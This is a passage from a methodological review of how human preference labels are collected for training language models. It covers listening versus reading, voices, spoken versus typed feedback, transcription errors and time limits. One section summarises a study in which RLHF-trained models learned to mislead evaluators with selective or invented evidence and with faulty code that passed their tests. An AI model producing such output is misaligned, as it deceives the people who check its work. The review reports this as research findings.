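| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The last three scores fell significantly when annotators listened. Most of the low marks for length and information went to answers that were too long or contained too much information. Relevance, helpfulness and correctness scores held steady, but they were already so close to the maximum that they could hardly rise, and the answers contained few errors for listeners to miss. A set with more bad answers would better test whether listeners judge correctness as well as readers do.

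Broukhim's listeners still gave higher ratings to longer answers, while Cho's complained about length. Both results could hold if extra length helps up to a point. PRISM's 50-word limit kept its answers short, whereas a later version of GPT-4 averaged 182 words in Cho and colleagues' tests when given only a basic instruction. Listeners also answered different questions in the two studies, and an annotator can find an answer too long but still think it is the better of two.

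Evidence from other kinds of annotation supports this. For *Speech vs. Transcript* (Sharma, Shon and colleagues, 2024), professional annotators summarised two-minute extracts from 1,002 radio interviews, some by listening and others by reading a transcript. The listeners' summaries averaged 57 words and the readers' 79, and the listeners kept fewer names and other specific details. An automatic measure rated the listeners' summaries as slightly more faithful to the source, but human judges considered the readers' summaries more factually consistent in 40% of comparisons, the listeners' in 23%, and the two equal in the rest. The judges had the transcript, however, which may have favoured summaries that stuck closely to its details. The medium may therefore also affect how annotators' work is evaluated.

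People can make some judgments about as well by listening as by reading. In *Hear Me Out* (2023), 49 crowdworkers judged whether documents were relevant to a search query, and those who listened were as accurate as those who read. However, listeners took almost twice as long as readers when a document exceeded 120 words. Listeners who were good at ignoring irrelevant material were also more accurate, so a listening task may call for different annotators from a reading task. The finding may not hold for judgments that depend on details, because relevance usually depends on the gist, which listeners retain better. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

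### The voice is part of the medium

Audio clips can use many different voices, and an annotator who dislikes the voice may mark down the answer. Listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' main experiment rated audio quality and the answer separately, but a one-standard-deviation increase in a clip's perceived audio quality was associated with a 7.8-point higher rating for the answer. To see which findings depended on the voice, the researchers repeated the listening task on 30 prompts with three other synthetic voices.

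| | Words per minute | Median gap behind a preference | Rating points per standard deviation of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | 35 | 5.3 |
| Original voice | 158 | 21 | 4.7 |
| Male voice, same software | 144 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Serena, a higher-pitched female voice | 131 | 16 | 3.0 |
| Chatterbox, the most expressive voice | 200 | 27 | 6.7 |

Listeners had smaller gaps than readers with every voice, but Chatterbox closed about 61% of the difference between the two groups in the adjusted averages. Only 15 to 17 people heard each new voice, too few to reliably distinguish Chatterbox's result from that of either the original voice or the text.

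The effect of length varied significantly between voices, and with Chatterbox it was larger than for text, so developers can't rely on audio to reduce length bias. The fastest voice had the largest length effect and the two slowest had the smallest. This is consistent with listeners minding the time an answer takes more than the number of words, but the four voices also differed in pitch, expression and software, any of which might explain the pattern. An experiment that played the same recordings at different speeds could isolate the effect of time.

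In another follow-up, listeners also heard the earlier conversation. When the user and assistant had different voices, the median gap behind a preference was 25 points, about the same as for readers of those prompts. When a single voice spoke both parts, the median fell to 11. Nearly half the single-voice group rated almost every answer similarly, so many of them may have stopped paying attention. Length had little effect on ratings in either version. Hearing the whole conversation, as people do with most voice products, therefore changed the results again.

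Asking whether a voice sounds human won't show whether people like listening to it. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic voices with recordings of actors. Listeners judged the synthetic voice more human in only 19% of comparisons, but preferred to talk to it in 36%. They preferred the most popular system in 49% of its comparisons, almost as often as the actors. Listeners tended to favour faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses on both questions. Girard and colleagues conclude that testing one voice per system can lead to wrong conclusions about which system people prefer.

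### What training on listeners' judgments changed

Cho and colleagues also collected SpeechPref, a set of more than 20,000 pairs of answers that annotators judged only by listening. The researchers generated the answers with three language models, four sets of instructions and several degrees of randomness, so that some would suit speech better than others. Annotators had to hear the request and both answers in full before choosing one and saying how much better it was.

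The researchers asked annotators which answer suited a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. They admitted annotators to the larger task only if their judgments in a trial agreed well enough with the researchers' own. SpeechPref therefore partly reflects the researchers' idea of a good spoken answer, as well as the preferences of people who heard the answers.

They used the data to train two small open models, OLMo and Falcon, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. They also tried adding instructions and examples of good spoken answers to the prompt, with and without the training.

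| Average words per answer | OLMo | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 211 | 45 |
| Trained on SpeechPref | 175 | 41 |
| Examples in the prompt | 109 | 48 |
| Both | 96 | 51 |

Combining the two methods worked best. In about three quarters of comparisons, listeners preferred the resulting answers to those of the original models or judged them equal. They also preferred the combination to the prompt alone, by 19 percentage points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon, although each comparison used only 60 pairs. OLMo's answers became much shorter. Falcon's were already short and got slightly longer, but they became easier to read by a standard formula, which suggests that the models learned more than to be brief.

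These results show that listeners' judgments are useful for training, but not that readers' judgments would have been worse, because the researchers never trained a model on readers' judgments of the same pairs. That comparison would bear most directly on a developer's choice, since differences between annotators matter only if they affect the trained model.

Prompting alone also worked well with a stronger model. With speech instructions, GPT-4's answers shrank from 182 words to about 40 and beat those of the trained Falcon. But 13.6% of them still contained lists or other material that a voice can't render, compared with 1.2% for Falcon after training. A developer can therefore remove much of what makes text unsuitable for speech simply by prompting, before collecting any preferences, so that listeners can spend their time on differences that an instruction doesn't fix.

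### Preferences from live speech

In all of these experiments, annotators judged answers to requests that someone else had written or chosen. Live spoken conversations let annotators judge answers to their own requests, but the designer still has to decide whether they hear the answers or read them. For *Mind the Gap* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), 484 people spoke their own requests to pairs of anonymous systems, which replied in text, and cast 7,500 votes. The votes therefore show what people like to read after speaking, not what they like to hear.

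Participants cited the level of detail most often when explaining their votes, in 31% of a sample of explanations, and they generally wanted more of it. Broukhim's readers also valued detail, while listeners seem to value it less. The most popular system transcribed the speech and passed it to a text model, and it ranked ahead of models that process audio directly. That ranking might change if participants had to listen to the answers.

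Speaking probably also affected what people asked. Half of a sample of 100 requests were knowledge questions, and participants rarely brought up mathematics or code, which are common in text chats. Even if the preferences transfer well, a developer who converts a text dataset to speech would train a voice assistant partly on requests that people rarely say aloud.

Some newer leaderboards rank systems separately by output medium. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models through users' blind choices in their own conversations. Gemini 3 Pro and Flash led when users spoke their prompts and read the answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio led when the answers were spoken. The different leaders are a good reason to keep the rankings separate, but they don't isolate the effect of listening, because spoken systems also differ in their voices and answers.

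In spoken conversation, people may prefer a system that isn't the best at completing tasks. In August 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview led its speech arena on overall preference but completed 74.6% of tasks in a separate test, while Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7%. Preference votes from live speech may partly reflect a pleasant voice or a quick reply, so a developer who wants to reward correct answers needs to measure correctness separately.

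### Matching the medium to the product

Annotators should normally receive outputs in the same medium as users. Users of a voice assistant can't skim past a digression, so annotators who read the responses will underestimate how annoying it is. For the same reason, annotators who listen should hear the product's own voice at its normal speed and, if the product is conversational, the earlier turns too. If the same model serves both text and voice, the developer can collect judgments in both media and record the medium of each, so that the reward model can learn different preferences for text and voice. None of these experiments tested products that show the text while speaking it, so developers of such products would have to run that comparison themselves.

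Converting text preferences to speech is easiest to defend when the reason for the preference still applies to a spoken answer. If readers rejected an answer because it was false or irrelevant, listeners should normally reject it too, provided they notice the problem. Short answers to self-contained questions are also reasonable to convert, especially when readers strongly preferred one of them. Conversion is much riskier when the preferred answer was longer or more detailed, when it won because of a table or a neat list, or when the message followed up on an earlier turn. Preferences about tone of voice or pacing can't come from text.

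A developer can check a converted dataset by asking a group of listeners and a new group of readers to judge a sample of the pairs again. If the listeners agree with the original choices about as often as the new readers do, conversion probably did little harm to the data. If they agree noticeably less often, the developer can use the pairs on which they differ to decide what to leave out or collect again. Both groups need the same number of judgments per pair, since more judgments make the winning response more stable.

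Audio models would be cheaper than listeners, but using them isn't yet a safe way to run this check. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, average ratings from three AI models correlated at about 0.7 with those of listeners. Like the ICC, that correlation covers all the answers, so agreement within pairs could still be poor. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that several audio judges were sensitive to the order of the clips. In a test of how they responded to richer content, one chose the second clip in 91.6% of the comparisons it decided. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the effect of order, but a developer would still need some human listeners to check whether the judge's choices match people's preferences.

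## Choose how annotators answer: clicking, typing or speaking

Annotators can listen to two answers and judge them with a click, as Broukhim's listeners did, or read the answers and reply aloud. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned annotators to click, type or speak their preferences between model outputs, but survey researchers have compared typed and spoken answers in several randomised experiments.

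### What each medium allows

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three kinds of feedback that annotators give: a yes or no to one output, a comparison of several outputs, and free-form comments on how the model could improve. Annotators can give the first two with a click, but they have to type or speak their comments.

Clicks are quick and need no interpretation before training, but the designer has to fix the options in advance. One annotator may choose answer A because it is shorter, and another because answer B gets a date wrong, but the reward model receives the same label from both. Scales can hide such differences too. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of German views on migration in which supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar average answers on an 11-point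 scale about restricting immigration. But when they explained their views in an interview, social cohesion took up 19% of what SPD supporters said and 9% of what FDP supporters said.

Typing lets people explain their answers, reread them and change them, but it is slow, especially on a phone. Speech is faster. *We Need to Talk* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza, 2024) cites research finding that people speak short messages in English about three times as fast as they type them. But someone who wants to change a sentence in a recording usually has to delete the recording and start again. Dictation is a compromise because the words appear on the screen as the person speaks, and the person can then edit them.

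| Response medium | What it allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Click | A fast choice between fixed options | The reason is lost |
| Typing | An explanation that the annotator can edit | Slow, so explanations tend to be short |
| Dictation | Speaking first and correcting the text afterwards | Needs a microphone and somewhere to talk |
| Recording | A long explanation with little effort | Hard to revise, needs transcription, and many people refuse |

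Annotators can still answer by clicking when the questions appear in a chat window. *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (Celino and Re Calegari, 2020) tested a survey that looked like a messaging app but relied mainly on buttons and star ratings. People preferred it to an ordinary form, and their answers were equally reliable and of higher quality. A developer who wants more engaged annotators may therefore be able to keep collecting answers by clicks.

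### Texting and talking to an interviewer

*Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* (Schober, Conrad and colleagues, 2015) analysed interviews with 634 iPhone users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text messages or speech, and to a human or automated interviewer. Everyone received the same 32 questions. The text group read each question and replied with a letter or number, while the voice group heard it and answered aloud.

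People rounded their numbers less when they answered by text than by voice. On four of the eight questions that asked for a number, the share of answers ending in 0 or 5 was lower by text, by 12 to more than 30 percentage points. The difference also changed the averages.

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of apps on the phone | 50.7 | 42.8 |
| Average number of songs on the phone | 480 | 692 |
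| Had smoked more than 100 cigarettes in their life | 46.4% | 36.6% |
| Exercised less than once a week | 25.4% | 12.9% |

Seven questions used the same scale, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The odds that a respondent gave the same answer to at least six of them were about half as high by text, although the margin of error ranged from a quarter as high to almost no difference. There was no detectable difference between human and automated interviewers in how often respondents rounded or gave identical answers.

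People disclosed more embarrassing information to the automated system than to a human interviewer, and more by text than by voice. The two effects appeared to be independent, so text had an advantage with either kind of interviewer. Schober and colleagues had no records to check the answers against, and assumed that franker answers were more accurate, as the Maryland study of graduates had found.

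Time pressure probably explains part of the difference in rounding. The typical gap was 16 seconds between messages in the text interviews and 4 seconds between turns in the voice interviews. Texters could stop to count, or look up how many songs they had. Texters whose interviews went more slowly also rounded less, though they may have been more careful people. Texters were more likely to be doing something else during the interview, such as watching television, but this didn't measurably harm their answers.

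The result suggests that annotators should be able to pause and check before they answer, particularly when they are looking for errors. It doesn't show that speaking itself makes people careless, because the voice group also had to listen to the questions and keep up with a conversation, which an annotator recording a comment at a screen doesn't have to do.

### Recording an answer alone

Two later sets of experiments come closer to that situation. In *Innovating the collection of open-ended answers* (2022), Gavras, Höhne and colleagues randomly assigned German smartphone users to type or record their answers to six questions about politics, such as what they thought of the chancellor, and 2,402 people finished the survey. Galasso and colleagues ran three surveys in Italy in 2023, on artificial intelligence, pensions and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and collected 7,766 answers. In both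 countries, nobody was listening live when people spoke.

| | Germany, typed | Germany, spoken | Italy, typed | Italy, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per answer | 24 | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Finished the survey | 87% | 55% | 98% | 65% |

The spoken answers were much longer than the typed ones. The largest difference in Germany was on the question about the Green party, where spoken answers averaged 39 words and typed answers 23. On the question about the country's most important problem, the difference was not statistically significant.

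Longer answers can simply be more repetitive, so Galasso and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to rate how informative each answer was. It rated about 12% of typed answers and 21% of spoken ones as highly informative. The researchers told it to ignore length, but length may still have affected the ratings, since the spoken answers were more than twice as long. A separate analysis of one question, partly coded by people, supports the finding. When asked at what age people should be able to retire, respondents who typed were more likely to propose a single rule for everyone, while those who spoke were more likely to distinguish between occupations or circumstances.

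Other experiments found smaller gains. *Information content in text and voice response formats for open-ended survey questions* reports that spoken answers in the United States were longer but only slightly more informative. Revilla and Couper (2026), in *Expanding Survey Response Options*, had human coders count the themes in Spanish answers about nursing homes. People encouraged to record their answers mentioned more themes than people who could only type, but both coders found this difference on only one of the two questions. Speech therefore seems to increase the information developers get per answer somewhat, but by much less than it increases the word count.

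The German and Italian studies give developers no good reason to expect simpler or richer words from speech once answer length is taken into account. A common measure of vocabulary divides the number of different words by the total number of words, and spoken answers scored lower on it in both studies. A lower ratio means less diversity, although Gavras and colleagues took it as a sign of more. The ratio also falls as an answer gets longer, because people repeat words like "the" and "and". On a second measure, Yule's K, which rises when words recur, the spoken vocabulary was richer in Germany and poorer in Italy.

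Gavras and colleagues also expected speech to be more emotional than typing, since people can't tone down a recording before they submit it. They scored the positive and negative words in each answer and found more extreme scores for speech on three of the six questions. Typed answers were more negative on the question about the far-right party AfD, and the other two questions showed no significant difference. So a developer can't assume that spoken feedback will contain stronger reactions than typed feedback.

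What people talked about changed more clearly. In Germany, typed answers mentioned specific policies and past events more often, while spoken ones contained more recent events, general judgments and thinking aloud. Only 30% to 70% of the ten most common topics were the same in both media, depending on the question. Each spoken answer tended to touch on more topics, but the typed answers as a group covered a wider range. The researchers measured that range with

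effective number of topics = 1/(t1² + t2² + … + tn²)

where each t is one topic's share of everything people said. Twenty equally common topics give 20, and the number falls when a few topics dominate. It was higher for typing on five of the six questions, by up to 4.1, though Gavras and colleagues could not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

Italian speakers also used first-person verbs more often, by 13 percentage points, and referred to their own experiences more often, by 3 points. A developer can learn things from a remark like "I tried this with my landlord and it didn't work" that a click can't convey, but a reward model trained on many such remarks might learn the circumstances of the people who like to talk.

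### Whether speech makes people more honest

Schober and colleagues found that people admitted more about smoking, sex and exercise by text, whereas Gavras and colleagues describe spoken answers as intuitive and spontaneous, and suggest that recordings might reduce social desirability bias. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gavras and colleagues did not measure honesty. They inferred spontaneity from the wording of political opinions, and someone who speaks spontaneously about politics may still be unwilling to say aloud how much they drink. According to Revilla and Couper, a later German experiment with four sensitive questions found no significant difference in sentiment or extremity between typed and recorded answers.

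The two studies also differed in how people answered. In Schober's study, texters only had to send a letter or a number, so they had no wording to compose or soften. Speakers had to answer a voice that was waiting for them, and anyone nearby could overhear. In Gavras's study, typists wrote sentences and had time to reconsider how each one sounded. Speakers pressed a button when they were ready, and no one responded to what they said.

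People in Schober's experiment also disclosed less by voice to the automated system, so the presence of a human interviewer can't explain everything. But that system still spoke and waited for a reply, unlike a recorder. An experiment that asked the same sensitive questions in all these ways could separate the causes. Wuttke and colleagues planned to compare how honest people felt they had been in typed and spoken interviews but didn't. They have released the data, so another team could do the analysis.

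Until someone does, clicking seems the safest way to collect judgments that might embarrass annotators, such as a preference for a crude joke or a partisan answer, because a click resembles the single-character texts that drew the most admissions. If the developer also wants reasons, recording annotators' speech may capture their first reactions better than typing does, but only if they are somewhere private. In a shared office, an annotator who clicked on the crude joke may say aloud that they chose it for its clarity.

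### Who refuses to speak, and who tires of typing

Many people won't answer by speaking. In the German experiment, 45% of those asked to record their answers dropped out, and about a quarter of the rest skipped any given question. Only about 40 of every 100 people assigned to speech answered a typical question, compared with 85 of every 100 assigned to typing. Spoken answers were longer on average, but multiplying the number of answers by their average length gives only about 1,400 words per question for every 100 people assigned to speech, compared with 2,050 for typing.

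Those who remain may also differ from those who leave. In Italy, speakers were slightly more likely to be male, to use a smartphone, to consider themselves good with technology and not to be retired. Some of the apparent effects of speaking could come from who was willing to speak, although the differences hardly changed when Galasso and colleagues adjusted for these characteristics.

Revilla and Couper tested ways to reduce the losses. They offered some people dictation or recording first, and a text box only if they tried to skip the question. They gave others all three options at once.

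| First question | Gave any answer | Used voice, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Text box only | 96% | – |
| Free choice | 84% | 22% |
| Dictation first | 76% | 81% |
| Recording first | 66% | 61% |

The figure for dictation is probably too high, because it counts everyone who clicked the dictation button, including people who then typed. Even giving people a free choice reduced the number of answers. Developers who offer voice as an option should therefore check that it doesn't reduce the total number of answers, and shouldn't expect most people to use it.

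Paid annotators may be less likely to drop out than survey respondents, since speaking is part of a job they have accepted. The selection might instead happen earlier, when people decide whether to take the job. Most of the survey respondents used phones, where typing is awkward. For annotators at a desktop keyboard, speaking may save less time, and spoken and typed answers may differ less in length.

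Long tasks give speech an advantage, but many people prefer to type. Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to an AI interview about migration by typed chat, by voice, or by whichever of the two they preferred. Of the 346 who had a choice, 72% chose chat. The researchers ended up with 571 usable interviews. They lost about a quarter of the records because participants had to enter a code by hand to link the interview to the survey, and other people dropped out, mostly from the group assigned to voice. The analysis included about 57% of the people who were assigned to or chose chat, and about 52% of those who were assigned to or chose voice.

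People who spoke produced 609 words on average, and people who typed produced 300. Typists wrote more at first, averaging about 52 words in their third reply, compared with a little over 40 for speakers. By the tenth reply, typists averaged 16 words, while speakers still averaged 42. Wuttke and colleagues interpret the typists' decline as fatigue. Many interviews had ended by the later replies, so those averages come from fewer people, but the researchers don't think this explains the gap.

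The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speaking rather than typing, because the voice group also heard the questions, could interrupt the interviewer, used a different interface and talked to a different model. Wuttke and colleagues warn that their results compare two whole systems. Among voice users, 44% reported a problem with giving answers, compared with 21% of chat users.

If annotators tire of typing, a developer who asks for a written reason for every comparison will get good explanations early in a session and only a few words later on. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of the pairs would spread the effort more evenly. Shuffling the order of the pairs for each annotator would prevent the same pairs from always getting the short explanations.

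Some annotation projects have moved from typing to speech to get more detail. For PixMo, a collection of image descriptions that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, annotators described pictures aloud for 60 to 90 seconds instead of writing about them. The developers reported that this produced more detailed descriptions in less time, and the recordings were evidence that the descriptions came from a person and not a language model. But more detailed descriptions don't imply that speaking would help annotators choose between two answers, which is a different task.

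### Turning reasons into training data

A reward model is usually trained on choices or scores, so a developer has to decide what to do with a comment such as "the first one is clearer, but it gets the deadline wrong".

One option is to give a language model the original answer and the comment, and have it write a corrected version. The developer can train on the corrected answer directly, or pair it with the original and label the correction as the better of the two. This uses the most specific part of the feedback, since the model learns what the deadline should have been and not just that something was wrong. It works only if the revision is an improvement. The revising model might fix the deadline but make the answer less clear, so people should compare a sample of the revised answers with the originals.

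Alternatively, a language model can extract scores from the comment. In this example, it might record that the first answer wins on clarity and the second on accuracy. The developer can then train a separate reward model for each quality, or combine the two scores using chosen weights. With a single click, the annotator would have had to weigh clarity against accuracy. However, if the annotator didn't mention tone, the language model may fill in a guess instead of leaving that score blank, and the guess will look like human data.

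The most cautious approach is to train on clicks and use the comments to check them. If an annotator clicks on A and then praises B, the developer can set that comparison aside or ask again. Comments can also reveal biases across a whole dataset. For example, if annotators mostly say they prefer longer answers because they are thorough, but a separate check finds no additional correct information in those answers, the developer has evidence of length bias. However, the reasons annotators give don't prove what caused their choices, because people may think of reasons afterwards. Having to give a reason might also make annotators favour answers that are easy to defend.

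### Where transcription and extraction add errors

Speech has to become text before most of these methods can use it. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI interviewers, cites error rates of about 5% of words for the best English transcription systems and about 11% for live transcription. If errors were spread evenly, a 25-word comment would contain at least one about 72% of the time at the lower rate and 94% at the higher one. Longer comments would contain more errors, which partly offsets the advantage of speech.

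Most of these errors are harmless, but a few reverse the meaning. Losing the end of "didn't" can turn a complaint into praise, and confusing "the first" with "the worst" changes the verdict. Closed questions are safer because the software can match speech against a short list of valid answers. Schober's automated system recognised 95.6% of spoken answers correctly, and the pattern of results was the same when people corrected the rest. Tirumala and colleagues point out that open comments have no such list.

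A correct transcript can still mislead the model that extracts the preference. Someone who thinks aloud may say "the first one, no, actually the second", and a hasty reading will pick the wrong answer. Counting positive and negative words is also unreliable, because "What a horrible situation, and it explains it so well" is praise for an answer about eviction. Transcripts also remove tone of voice, so a sarcastic "oh great, another list" may count as approval.

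Mistakes that reverse preferences weaken what the reward model learns. If a share s of annotators prefer A, and transcription and extraction together reverse a share f of all verdicts at random, the recorded share is

s′ = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f

If 75% of annotators prefer A and 5% of verdicts are reversed, 72.5% of the recorded verdicts favor A, and the learned gap between the two scores falls from 1.10 to 0.97. If 10% are reversed, 70% favor A and the gap falls to 0.85. A still ranks higher in both cases, but the preference looks weaker than it is.

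Real transcription errors aren't random. Tirumala and colleagues note that transcription may be less accurate for people with strong accents. Their preferences would then be reversed more often and have less influence on the model, even if they contributed as many comments as everyone else. A developer who looks only at the average error rate would miss this.

The simplest way to keep transcription errors from changing a verdict is to let annotators click on it and use speech only to explain their reasons, though errors can still distort the explanation. If annotators can't click, perhaps because they are testing an assistant while cooking, the system can read the verdict back and ask them to confirm it. Dictation lets annotators check the transcribed text on a screen, and doesn't require the developer to store anyone's voice. But a developer who keeps the recordings can transcribe them again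 with more accurate software and listen to the tone of doubtful comments.

Developers who do rely on extracted verdicts can estimate the error rate by asking a random sample of annotators to click as well as speak. If the two disagree on 5% of pairs and the click is right, then f is 0.05, and a recorded share can be corrected with

s = (s′ − f)/(1 − 2f)

which turns 72.5% back into 75%. The sample should be large enough to estimate f separately for different accents and languages, because a single correction would be too small for the people whom the software understands least.

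## Choose whether to limit time, and what to do with response times

Developers can influence or just record how long annotators take, whether they click or speak. Shortening judgments makes each label cheaper but may encourage annotators to take shortcuts. Recording response times costs almost nothing, and the times may show how strongly someone prefers an answer, because people usually decide faster when one option seems clearly better.

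### Four ways to set the pace

Applied to the pace of annotation, Krosnick's theory of satisficing leads to these predictions:

| Arrangement | Expected effect on satisficing |
|---|---|
| Hard limit: the task closes after a set time | More shortcuts if there isn't enough time to read both answers, little effect otherwise |
| Pay per task | More shortcuts, because each one raises hourly earnings |
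| Free pacing with hourly pay | Depends on the annotator's own motivation, since hurrying earns nothing |
| Enforced minimum: the buttons unlock after a set time | Fewer shortcuts among people who hurry for money, no effect on people who look away while they wait |

Developers can combine these arrangements. At 50 cents per comparison, a 90-second minimum caps earnings at $20 an hour, so annotators can't earn more by skimming faster. However, they might still skim for ten seconds and do something else for the remaining eighty.

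Using the same time limit for every pair can also distort the data. Three minutes is plenty for two 50-word answers, but most people need more than ten minutes to read two 1,500-word answers. Annotators might judge short pairs by their content and long pairs by their appearance, and the reward model would learn a different standard for each. Developers can avoid this by scaling the time limit, or the minimum time, with the number of words.

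### What experiments with deadlines found

A randomised test of time limits on preference labels is hard to find. The closest experiment used a different kind of judgment. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their answer. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules, in random order. The basic rule paid a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. Another paid the bonus only if the correct answer came within 30 seconds, and showed a timer. People could still answer late, so the deadline was softer than one that closes the task.

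Participants averaged about 30 seconds per review under the basic rule. The deadline cut this to 20 seconds, even though it allowed as much time as they normally took. Their accuracy fell slightly. The harm was clearest among people who also saw a written explanation of the AI's verdict, who became worse both at accepting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith attribute this to rushing.

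The experiment probably understates how much a deadline can reduce accuracy, because people identify fake reviews only about 55% of the time, which left little room for accuracy to fall, and because the reviews were short, at 45 to 120 words. Under the third rule, people lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. The penalty didn't slow them down, and its effects on how they used the advice were mixed, so raising the stakes isn't a dependable way to make annotators careful.

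Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set time limits on judgments of model output in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had 3 minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In a programming task, ten students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF.

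| | Wrong decisions by evaluators | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved them more often. In the first reading comparison, evaluators' judgments became less accurate than chance. After training, the reading model's arguments contained more selective or invented evidence, and more of the faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

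Evaluators had the same time limit before and after RLHF, so the increase in mistakes came from the outputs and doesn't show that the limit caused mistakes. The limit may have made the problem worse, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Reading a full passage in 3 minutes would take about five times the normal reading speed, so evaluators had to search the passage or trust the model's quotations. To measure the limit's effect, researchers would need to give some evaluators more time with the same outputs.

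Collecting training data without a time limit may not be enough to prevent the problem. The reward model in the first row learned from people who judged arguments with no time limit, yet approvals of wrong outputs still rose by 24 points. However, the final evaluators did have a time limit, which weakens this evidence.

Wen and colleagues also paid people for accuracy, but their payments show how easily an incentive can fail to reward careful work. Each reading judgment earned $3 if correct and $1.50 if wrong. Guessing would therefore earn $2.25 on average, while someone who was right 58% of the time, about the rate before RLHF, would earn $2.37, or roughly 12 cents more.

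In the programming task, evaluators also stated their confidence. A correct answer with full confidence earned $9, a wrong one earned $1, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone who guessed and claimed to be certain could therefore expect $5. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. A developer who paid annotators this way would get very few ties, even on pairs that are equal.

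Free pacing with hourly pay is the safer default until someone tests time limits on preference labels. A developer who needs a limit to control costs can set it well above the time annotators take in a pilot, since people may speed up under a limit even when they have enough time. Leaving a random part of the collection untimed also gives the developer a way to check the limit, which is too tight if timed annotators miss more planted errors, or favour longer answers more, than untimed ones.

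### How long annotators wait for an answer

Pacing also includes how fast the outputs arrive. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, randomly assigned 240 people to an assistant whose first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Everyone used GPT-4o, and after the first word the text always appeared at the same speed. Participants used the assistant for three writing or advice tasks and then rated its responses on seven 7-point scales.

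The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Responses were also rated less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44), but the difference between 2 and 20 seconds was not significant. The wait had no detectable effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, or on whether the quality met expectations.

The significant differences are about 0.3 standard deviations, larger than most of the mode effects in surveys. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Others found it frustrating or suspected a technical fault, especially after long waits. Participants wrote their own prompts and gave one overall rating after all three tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a delay would change a choice between two particular answers.

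The time a model takes to respond could matter when annotators compare a fast model with a slow one. A reward model receives only the text, so if annotators rate the slower model higher because it seems to be thinking, the reward model may learn to reward some feature of its writing instead, such as length or a cautious tone. Developers can prevent this by waiting until both answers are ready and showing them together. PRISM partly did this by showing each answer only once it was complete.

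### What hurrying does to a preference

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for quick decisions between two options, describes how a person's choice and response time might depend on each other. As someone compares outputs A and B, evidence for one or the other accumulates from zero. It moves towards A at an average rate v, called the drift, but random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a boundary at +a, and B when it reaches −a.

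A strong preference means a large drift. The boundary represents caution, because someone with a higher a waits for more evidence before deciding. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability of choosing A is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

and the average decision time is

E[T] = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When v is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2av, so caution plays the same role as the rationality coefficient β. Since tanh(av) equals 2P − 1, the two formulas combine into

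(2P − 1)/E[T] = v/a

Suppose that v is 1 and that annotators respond to a deadline by halving their caution.

| | Unhurried, a = 1 | Hurried, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 88% | 73% |
| Average decision time | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Score gap learned from choices, 2av | 2 | 1 |
| Choices divided by time, v/a | 1 | 2 |

The annotators like A just as much in both columns, but the hurried preference looks half as strong from the choices alone. Dividing by time makes it look twice as strong. Adding response times therefore doesn't automatically correct for hurry, and a developer who mixes timed and untimed labels could introduce a new error. Multiplying the last two rows gives 2v², which is 2 in both columns, so a method that uses both quantities can recover v if it has enough judgments under each condition to estimate P and the average time.

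Hurrying annotators can yield less information per hour, even though it cuts decision time by 70%, because they still have to read the outputs. Suppose reading takes 60 seconds, an unhurried decision takes another 20, and a hurried one takes 6. In an hour, an annotator produces 45 unhurried labels or about 55 hurried ones. By the usual statistical measure of how much information a choice gives about v, a hurried label in this example gives 47% as much as an unhurried one, so the 55 hurried labels give only as much information as about 26 unhurried ones.

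The model also understates the harm that hurry can do, because it assumes that hurried annotators weigh the same evidence and simply stop sooner. They may look at different evidence. An answer with neat headings and a wrong date might win after ten seconds but lose after two minutes, which in the model would mean that the drift had changed direction.

### Using time to measure the strength of a preference

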